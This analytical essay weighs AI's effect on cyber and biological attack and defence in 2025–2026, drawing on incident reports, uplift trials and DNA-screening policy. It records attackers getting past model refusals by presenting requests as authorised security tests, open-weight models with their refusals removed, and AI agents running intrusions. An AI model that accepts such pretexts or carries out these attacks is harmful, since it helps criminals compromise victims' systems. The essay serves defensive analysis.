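Products also share code, so when a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its current router, attackers can check whether the model it stopped supporting five years ago has the same one. Even if the old router has a finite number of flaws, the manufacturer will never fix them, so its owner can only replace it, disconnect it or put something in front of it that blocks the attack.

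### How expert judgements have changed

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, came out in September 2025, before any of these experiments. Withers judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance by letting them watch more systems and react faster. Withers also gave three reasons why this might not last, and the evidence since then supports some more than others.

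Withers's first worry was cost. If the best results require running a model for a long time, defenders may be unable to afford that for everything they own, while attackers can concentrate on one part. In the example above, attackers who put all their effort into a tenth of the program would search that part slightly faster than the defenders, and would be first to find about 53 of its 100 flaws instead of ten. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig's version of this worry, that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Willison points out that users of open-source code can share the cost of securing it. Firefox has about 200 million users, so a $1 million search would cost half a cent per user. A hospital with custom software has nobody to share the cost with, so Withers's worry seems right in that case.

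Withers also thought AI might eventually carry out whole attacks at machine speed, though models at the time could manage only tasks of low or medium difficulty. Open-weight models have since carried out such attacks in simulations, sooner than Withers's cautious wording suggested.

The third reason was that attackers can tolerate failures and accidental damage that defenders usually can't. Defenders' need for reliability still explains much of the delay in patching.

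Experts' judgements from 2026 vary with what they were assessing. Holley was describing a well-staffed browser team. According to Axios, the Five Eyes agencies warned in June that they expected threats to accelerate within months. Moody's said in October that nobody had publicly documented a fully autonomous criminal campaign on the scale seen in the laboratories' own tests, but that the barriers to one were probably temporary. It listed restricted access to frontier models as one barrier, which GLM-5.3 has already weakened.

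Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence team, thinks company boards confuse a real surge in the discovery of flaws with a surge in attacks that exploit them, which "hasn't materialized". Beek's evidence ends in September, too soon after GLM-5.3's release to show what happens next. These views are mostly compatible. AI has probably made people safer if their software updates itself, and less safe if they depend on updates that arrive late or never.

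### Automated repair and safer languages

AI could also help defenders fix flaws faster. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws, and Mozilla says it uses frontier models to fix bugs as well as find them. This removes some of the work of writing a fix, but an engineer still has to check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else.

Abbasi wants to go further and let software install fixes automatically once it has confirmed that a machine is at risk. This is sensible for office laptops, and many organisations already do something close to it. If a machine keeps a patient alive, it is better to try the fix on a spare device first. One bad automatic update can also disable thousands of machines on the same day. Releasing updates to a small group first limits the damage but leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

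Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to repair other companies' products without waiting for the maker. This is one of the few ideas that could help owners of abandoned software. However, the owner may be unable to install a changed program on a locked device, the repair may conflict with the maker's next update, and it may be unclear who is responsible if the device then fails.

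Xiao and colleagues think that producing fewer flaws is a more durable solution. Much old software is written in languages such as C and C++, which let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors before the program runs, or stop the program when one occurs. At least three of the five most common weaknesses that Verizon found in CISA's list are memory errors of this kind. Protections built into processors and compilers can also make whole families of exploits useless, even when the underlying error remains.

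These measures reduce the number of flaws attackers can use more than faster patching does. Suppose a safer language cut the number of new flaws in the earlier example from one a day to one every five days. Even if neither side searched any faster, the attackers' private supply would fall from ten flaws to two, and the number of published flaws open at the slow organisation would fall from 41 to about eight. But developers can still make mistakes in a safe language, such as failing to check a password, and rewriting a large program can introduce new errors. The old router also stays vulnerable until somebody replaces it.

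## What attackers have done with AI so far

Criminals and spies used AI in many attacks in 2025 and 2026, but investigators have rarely confirmed that anyone ran an unrestricted model on a private machine. To judge how much an attack shows about open-weight models, it helps to know whether the attackers used AI, whether the model was open-weight, whether they ran it themselves or used a hosted copy, and whether the attack would have failed without it. Investigators can often tell whether attackers used AI, but hardly ever whether the attack would have failed without the model.

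### What happened in "Black October"

Security experts were calling October 2026 "Black October" before the month was over. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes four very different kinds of event under that name: researchers disclosed serious flaws, companies made ordinary mistakes, AI agents did things nobody had authorised, and criminals broke into real systems. Only the criminal break-ins are evidence of what attackers can do.

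Some of the largest break-ins may have had nothing to do with AI. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reports that in October a new criminal group called n0n broke into more than 40 ports and shipping businesses, apparently through one company that supplied their software. The group demanded $1.2 billion in total, and most of the victims refused to pay. In the same month, an intruder put malware on more than 26,700 rented desktop machines at the Japanese provider Onamae. Cimpanu attributes neither attack to AI, so not all of October's damage should be counted as the result of better models.

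### PHP2Shell

The month's most alarming flaws were a pair called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. They were in PHP, the programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use.

Silcock (2026), a developer who disclaims any expertise in security, says in the blog post *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found two software flaws before attackers did, using the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working for OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Human auditors had reported one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it. The models' main contribution was to turn a theoretical problem into a working attack.

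News of the flaws then leaked, and PHP's developers brought the fix forward by a day, to 21 October. Calif had released a video of the exploit working, and another company published its own fixes six hours early. Many organisations took their sites offline while they waited. Silcock lists the Wikimedia Foundation, parts of the British government and Japanese banks among those affected. Much of the early disruption therefore came from precautions and would have happened even if no attack had succeeded.

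Accounts differ on when the attacks began. Silcock says attackers were already using the flaws when the fix came out. CISA said that day that it had seen no attacks using them. It confirmed such attacks only on 26 October, when it gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems. Both accounts could be right if the first attempts failed.

The best-documented break-ins came on 25 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes findings by Dream, an Israeli security company. An attacker with suspected links to China found about 19,000 firewalls of one make on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 targets in four countries, and took full control of 25. Three of those were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker then stole login details. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked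 network*, reports that the attacker took over 24 firewalls, not 25.

Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested a model had helped write them. So the attacker very probably used AI, and had both closed and open-weight models ready. But the installed tools don't show which model did which job. DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access to their models on their own servers, so the attacker could have used open-weight models without running one privately.

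It is unclear whether the attack would have failed without AI. The attacker built a custom exploit within four days of the fix. A skilled team working by hand might have needed longer, giving some owners time to protect their firewalls. But these firewalls used PHP 8.0, which PHP's developers stopped supporting in 2023. The owners therefore depended on the firewall's maker for a fix, so a slower attacker might still have been in time.

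First reports of attacks can easily be wrong. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency and obtained password data within two hours. It later withdrew the link to PHP2Shell. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Unit 42 could not confirm how the attackers had got in. As evidence that they used an AI agent, Unit 42 cited commands that produced neatly labelled, machine-readable output. That is a reasonable clue, but a tidy human programmer might write similar commands.

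The same article reports that suspected North Korean hackers were probing 216 vulnerable systems from 21 hijacked machines. Probing shows an intent to attack, but it doesn't mean the hackers broke into any of the systems.

### The GitLab flaw

GitLab is a service that programmers use to store and share code, and many organisations run their own copy. On 12 October, GitLab's developers fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used the flaw against the server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system.

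CISA added the GitLab flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 29 October, 17 days after the fix. CrowdSec's *GitLab Server Takeover (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026) reports that 102 internet addresses sent requests matching the attack between 4 and 9 November. GitLab had already patched the copies it runs itself, so the danger was to organisations that had to install the fix themselves.

One would expect this pattern if attackers were using models to turn fixes into exploits, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3, but one would also have expected it before such models existed. A request looks the same to the server whether a model or a person wrote it, so the pattern alone can't show whether AI was involved.

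### The INC and Gentlemen affiliates

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups that write it often let other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. In October, the security company SOCRadar found seven servers that affiliates of two such groups, INC and The Gentlemen, had left open to the internet. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, says the servers also held stolen passwords and 46 versions of the ransomware.

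The messages came from 133 sessions with AI models, and SOCRadar estimated that the operation had targeted 62 organisations. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a human operator wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and the models carried out the steps.

The affiliates reached the models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models. SOCRadar calls these "commercial models", which means they were hosted, but some may still have been open-weight because OpenRouter offers both open-weight and closed models. The affiliates controlled the models with OpenCode, a free, open-source coding agent that works with both kinds. Reports that criminals used "open-source AI" sometimes refer only to software like OpenCode, not to the model it runs on.

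When a model refused, the operator usually rewrote the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Models with their safety training removed were easy to download by then, so the operator apparently found it easier to get around a good hosted model's refusals than to use a worse model or run one privately. If that is typical, unrestricted models have so far added little to what such criminals can do. That could change quickly if closed models' safeguards became harder to bypass.

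The affiliates got in mostly through ordinary weaknesses. They used known flaws, one of them from 2024, and reused passwords, which SOCRadar says helped them most. At one victim, the same password worked for remote access, servers, backups and security tools. The affiliates' own records show mixed results against the better security products. A competent criminal could have done much of this without AI, though perhaps not to 62 organisations.

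### Whether The Gentlemen ran their own models

The Gentlemen's internal chats are a rare record of criminals discussing open-weight models. Part of them, covering November 2025 to April 2026, leaked in May 2026.

The group's administrator said he had built its control panel in three days with AI, but warned that users still had to understand and correct the code. He liked DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi for this kind of work. In April another member recommended a version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.5 with its refusals removed. A third suggested renting graphics chips and using Qwen to sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026).

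Investigators who read the leak differ on whether the group went ahead. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) concludes that the idea remained theoretical, and quotes the member who proposed it as saying "I have no idea how to do that". Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) includes a timeline that lists a rented graphics chip for data analysis in April. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because renting a chip doesn't prove that the analysis worked.

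The group probably had the hardware to run the Qwen model it shared. The model has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits each. One member already had a computer for guessing passwords with a top gaming graphics card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. The group could have run the model at home if somebody had known how, and that skill is small enough that they will soon learn it.

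The group also used closed models. Ransom-ISAC quotes a message proposing to use GPT and Claude in ransom negotiations. The group's chats show that it got in through badly protected network devices, guessed passwords and access bought from other criminals. AI saved the members some time on programming, but the generous share they paid affiliates probably did more for the group's growth. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* quotes a report that gives open-weight models much more credit than the chats support. The report lists "a few open-weight models with the safety filters removed" among the things the group needed to reach 483 victims in 66 countries.

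### Other cases from 2026

Several other investigations in 2026 found attackers using closed models. CrowdStrike, a security company, examined four groups that attacked targets between May and August, including at least 15 health organisations in Argentina. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. Attackers again commonly got round the safeguards by presenting their work as authorised testing. All four groups had found ways to run their attacks for fairly long periods without a human, so the step-by-step approval in the SOCRadar case seems to have been partly a choice.

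A separate campaign used Claude Code to get into the administration pages of 429 websites and steal more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026).

In November, Bitdefender described a 3AM ransomware attack on European schools. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls it a hybrid operation, part human and part AI agent, and the first of its kind the company had investigated. At the end of the month, the security company CloudSEK reported that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group had used the AI agent OpenCode to run break-ins. The affiliate set the targets and approved sensitive actions. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), most attempts failed. The affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands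 of British internet addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The break-ins that worked relied on leaked passwords and a single unpatched flaw in another program.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all but one, a case of somebody copying a model's abilities, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Most of the well-documented attacks therefore involved models weaker than the best of their time, and happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. They are weak evidence of what attackers will do with those two.

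### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known earlier case involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

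Anthropic was monitoring Claude's use, but the attackers still got into some of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. It noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts over the next ten days and warned the victims. It could reconstruct what the attackers had asked for and how much the model had done. If the attackers had used a private model, the public would know about the campaign only if a victim had noticed it or the attackers had been careless.

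### Would the attacks have failed without AI?

| Case | Did the attackers use AI? | Model | Private or hosted | Would it have failed without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Yes | Claude (closed) | Hosted | Unclear, but it would have needed many more people |
| The Gentlemen's own members | Yes, mainly for programming | Open-weight and closed | Accounts of private use differ | Probably not |
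| CrowdStrike's four groups | Yes | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Claude hosted, DeepSeek unclear | Unclear |
| Theft of Ukrainian records | Yes | Claude | Hosted | Unclear |
| INC and Gentlemen affiliates | Yes | Not identified | Hosted | Probably not, but it might have reached fewer victims |
| PHP2Shell firewalls | Very probably | Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi available | Unclear | Unclear |
| GitLab | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
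| Rhysida affiliate | Yes | Not identified | Unclear | Probably not |

None of these cases clearly depended on an unrestricted model that the attacker ran privately. This is some evidence that such models had not yet changed what criminals could do by the autumn of 2026. It fits Lambert's observation that the October trouble mostly affected companies with large digital products.

But the last column can mislead, because AI may increase the number of victims even when no single break-in needed it. A human could have got in with a reused password just as easily, but without AI the criminals might never have got round to that company. If AI lets the same gang attack 50 organisations a month instead of ten, and one attack in ten succeeds either way, the number of victims rises from one a month to five. To detect that increase, investigators would have to count how many victims each criminal reaches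 and compare that number with earlier years, because it wouldn't show up in any single break-in.

### Fraud and abusive imagery

The effect of volume is clearest in fraud. If a gang sends a million messages and one recipient in 10,000 loses $1,000, the gang takes $100,000. If a model lets it send five million messages and makes each one twice as likely to succeed, it takes $1 million. The messages are ordinary enough for a small model running on a laptop to write. The open-weight lag hardly matters for this kind of harm, because downloadable models have been good enough for years.

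Good figures are scarce, since victims seldom know whether a model wrote the messages they received. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that in 2025 scams whose operators paid sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. AI probably explains only part of that difference. Large gangs can afford more tools of every kind, so they would have taken more money anyway.

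Defenders don't have to stop every attempt here. If banks blocked 90% of the payments in the example, the gang's takings would fall back to $100,000.

AI-generated sexual images of children are the clearest case of serious harm from models that people run privately. These models generate images or video, not text, but their release creates the same problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then make as many images as they wanted offline. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect where its analysts looked, but hardly all of it. Each new video does harm even if it is no more sophisticated than earlier ones.

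Hosted models can also produce abusive material on a huge scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature for everyone, which would be impossible with a model already on people's computers.

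### Why the public evidence is weak

Most of what is known about how attackers use AI comes from developers of closed models, who read their own logs, and from investigators, who find servers or chats that criminals failed to protect. An attacker who runs a model privately and secures the server doesn't show up in either source.

Known cases could greatly understate how often attackers run open-weight models privately. Suppose half of all attackers do this and the other half use closed models. If investigators learn about 1% of the first group and 50% of the second, private models will account for only about 2% of known cases. The true figures are unknown, so we can't conclude from the small number of confirmed private cases that private use is rare.

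Exposed servers are better evidence than developers' logs, because they can reveal any model the criminals used. In the CrowdStrike and SOCRadar cases, they revealed mostly hosted models, which suggests that many ordinary criminals prefer them. But careless criminals are the most likely to leave a server exposed, and careful ones probably have more reason to run a model privately.

Some attackers also use other people's models. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and attackers sent it their full instructions. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the attackers wanted the model to find and break into new targets for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone for approval. The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing, and any records point to the owner first. The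 distinction between private and hosted models is therefore less clear, because attackers may be able to use a model on a company's own server without paying for it.

AI may also make attackers harder to identify, which is a separate problem from identifying their model. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. Even when investigators have the attackers' scripts, they can often tell only that some model probably wrote them.

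Victims have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and fear of lawsuits. Ransomware groups usually publish the names of victims who don't pay, so those who do may never be counted. Check Point Research notes this about its own list of The Gentlemen's victims. Ransom-ISAC could confirm only 66 victims from the leaked chats, about 16% of those the group had named in public.

The companies that publish these investigations also gain from alarm. SOCRadar uses a banner above *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) to ask readers whether their AI logins are among those stolen from 80,000 organisations, and it sells a service that looks for stolen logins. Anthropic has a different interest, since each misuse case it catches advertises monitored models. These interests do not make the findings false, and readers can check SOCRadar's against details such as the address of the exposed server.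 But companies have little reason to report the many attacks in which they looked for AI and found none, and without those reports nobody can work out what share of attacks involves AI.

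## Whether defences against biological attack can keep up

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas an attacker can target software almost entirely from a keyboard. This gives defenders physical steps to guard. But a disease that spreads between people continues to do harm after the attacker has stopped, and protecting a population takes time.

A model can supply advice but not materials, so the danger added by unrestricted models depends on how much a lack of knowledge has held attackers back. Researchers have tested how well models answer questions, asked experts to grade plans that people wrote with a model's help, and watched novices work in a laboratory. The laboratory trials provide the best evidence and the least alarming results, but the only large trial used models from mid-2025.

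### What models know

Models overtook most experts on written tests some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

People with little training can use some of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices could have got more out of the models.

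Models can also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents three tasks that need both biology and programming, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. In one task, the agents wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and a real robot later carried out one model's instructions successfully. Another task was to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, which are one of the main defences against biological attack.

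These tests are the weakest evidence about real attacks, because experts write the questions and can usually tell when an answer is wrong. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, and may not notice a bad answer until weeks of work have failed.

### How experts judge people's plans

In a planning study, volunteers write a plan and experts mark it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main studies of this kind. In 2024, a comparison of 15 teams found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams with only the web. A later trial found that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and those with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

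AISI found that non-experts with a model and the internet were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that AISI tested this in a real laboratory, which makes it stronger evidence than scores on a written test.

These numbers have probably risen steadily, but the studies used different tasks, people and marking schemes, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their estimates directly. Marks can also overstate how well a plan would work. An examiner might give 90% to a plan that gets nine of its ten essential decisions right, even though the one mistake would make it fail.

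### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

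| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the three core tasks that experts and forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Actual completion of the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Success at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to whether people finished, but they did seem to help with parts of the work. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

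The trial recorded only nine successes. With completion rates this low, it would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The conditions were also easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and it never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks. However, an attacker could study in the evenings, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks.

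### Why the models didn't help more

Many people took the result as proof that practical skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. All three work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with researchers at RAND.

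They focused on a task that began with a design choice people could make entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those orders as correct. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) then succeeded, which made the hands-on work look very hard. But many people had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, often because a model had advised them badly. Only 29 had used a design and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

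If a better model had given all 60 people the right design and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the tasks. Still, it suggests that bad advice caused a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

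The main reason not to be reassured by the trial is that its models were weaker, at least in general ability, than those an attacker can now run privately. Participants used the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025, with the companies' safety classifiers off, so in that respect they had something close to an unrestricted model. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

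Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The other laboratory studies are very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared five novices who had a model with five who didn't. The group with the model did somewhat better, but one or two people could account for the difference. An eight-person study by Anthropic found no evidence of uplift.

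### Who gains most from a model

SecureBio's scientists think people overestimate how much of a barrier inexperience is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

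The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, but hardly anyone got through the whole sequence. The number of graduates is a less convincing argument. If that many people gain the basic skills every year and biological attacks are still very rare, something else must be holding attacks back, either a lack of motive or a lack of the expert judgement that takes years to acquire. A model might supply some of that judgement, though it can't give anyone a motive.

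People with training may therefore gain more from a model than novices do, but no laboratory trial has measured this. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers, who mainly lack practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment, and insiders, who already have laboratory access. A state programme already has so much capability that it gains the least in relative terms, but even a small absolute improvement could matter.

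### Biological safeguards in open-weight models

Some open-weight models refuse some biological questions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions. It answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models did, and in more detail. Well-known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the test does not show how useful the model would be.

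CAISI calls these results a lower bound, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Unless the developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, an attacker could then use most of the model's knowledge, which seems to be considerable in GLM-5.2's case. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. This is one of very few estimates of how far open-weight models lag in biology, and it comes from a second-hand press report.

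### Screening DNA orders

Defenders can't count on the model to refuse, so they have to rely on blocking the physical steps of an attack and limiting the damage. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that lays out nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter other states.

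Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This stops people who need to buy dangerous DNA and have no good reason to want it. It does not stop an insider who already works with a dangerous organism.

A DNA supplier can start screening within months, because the software exists and many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for well over a decade. Getting every supplier to screen requires laws in many countries, which will probably take years. In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), an article about five worrying uses of Claude by scientists, found that gaps in DNA screening remained.

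Partial screening gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If nine in ten suppliers screen, an attacker who tried them at random would on average be refused nine times before finding one that doesn't. Each refusal could lead to an arrest if suppliers reported refusals to one another and to the police. Without such reports, the refusals would do almost nothing to stop the attacker.

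ABC-Bench also suggests that AI agents are becoming better than most experts at getting past suppliers' screening. Suppliers can use the same agents to find the weaknesses first. Biology does resemble software here, because a supplier can update its screening program as easily as any other program. The difficulty, again, is that some suppliers don't.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Disease surveillance gives more time to respond to an attack, though it doesn't stop one. If infections double every week, health officials who notice the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gain between six and seven doublings, or about 46 days.

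Hospitals notice new diseases when enough patients have unusual symptoms, which can be too late if people are infectious for a long time before they feel ill. Laboratories can find some diseases earlier by testing sewage. A country that already has the laboratories can add a known disease to its sewage tests within weeks. An unfamiliar disease is harder to detect, because the laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and recognise that something is new. Only small programmes have done this routinely. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (August 2026) still lists outbreak surveillance among the places where the world could reduce the risk.

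### Protective equipment and clean air

Respirators, ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light work even if no one has identified the disease. That makes them especially useful against an attacker who can choose a disease that has no vaccine.

Defences don't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. If each infected person infects three others on average, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Suppose respirators halve transmission and cleaner air halves it again. Each person then infects 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out, whereas with only one of these measures each person would infect 1.5 others and it would keep growing.

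A government can hand out respirators in days if it has stockpiled them, but hospitals in rich countries ran short in early 2020, and manufacturers needed months to catch up. Stockpiles are generally meant for health workers, though a severe pandemic would also keep workers away from power stations and food warehouses. Improving the air in a country's buildings takes years. American engineers published a standard for reducing airborne infection indoors in 2023, but building owners can ignore it unless a local building code adopts it.

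### Vaccines and treatments

A vaccine can end an outbreak, but it arrives late. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by earlier standards. Since 2021, governments and vaccine developers have aimed to cut this to 100 days. The table shows, for a hypothetical outbreak that health officials notice at 100 infections, why a vaccine in 100 days would not be enough by itself.

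| Infections double every | Infections after 100 days | After 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million | Nearly everyone who can catch it |
| 14 days | 14,000 | About 1 billion |
| 28 days | 1,200 | 320,000 |

How much a vaccine can still achieve therefore depends on measures that slow the spread. Moving from the first row to the third cuts infections at 100 days by a factor of more than 1,500, and already stockpiled equipment could achieve much of that reduction.

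AI may speed up vaccine design, but in 2020 developers had Covid-19 vaccine candidates within weeks and spent most of the year on trials and manufacturing. Governments can prepare for those stages by paying for spare factory capacity and by testing vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. In August 2025, the United States instead cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers can adapt fastest. Existing treatments and stockpiled vaccines help immediately, but only against diseases that somebody prepared for.

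If three of these layers work independently and each stops 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get past all three. This calculation does not hold for insiders, who get past several layers at once because their laboratory access already gives them materials, equipment and an innocent explanation.

### Whether small attacks would come first

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting, assuming that a minor attack would alarm governments before a catastrophic one became possible. The record of past attacks offers some support, since the median death toll among non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. Alexander adds that the agents people have usually chosen don't scale up well, and that the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything.

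Even capable groups have had little success with biological attacks. A religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but none of its biological attacks in the early 1990s is known to have killed anyone. The deadliest of the three cases was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist with years of experience at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

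Aum had the motive, money and equipment for a biological attack, but seems to have lacked the judgement to notice and correct its mistakes. Models now outscore most experts on troubleshooting, so Aum's failure offers less reassurance about similar groups today.

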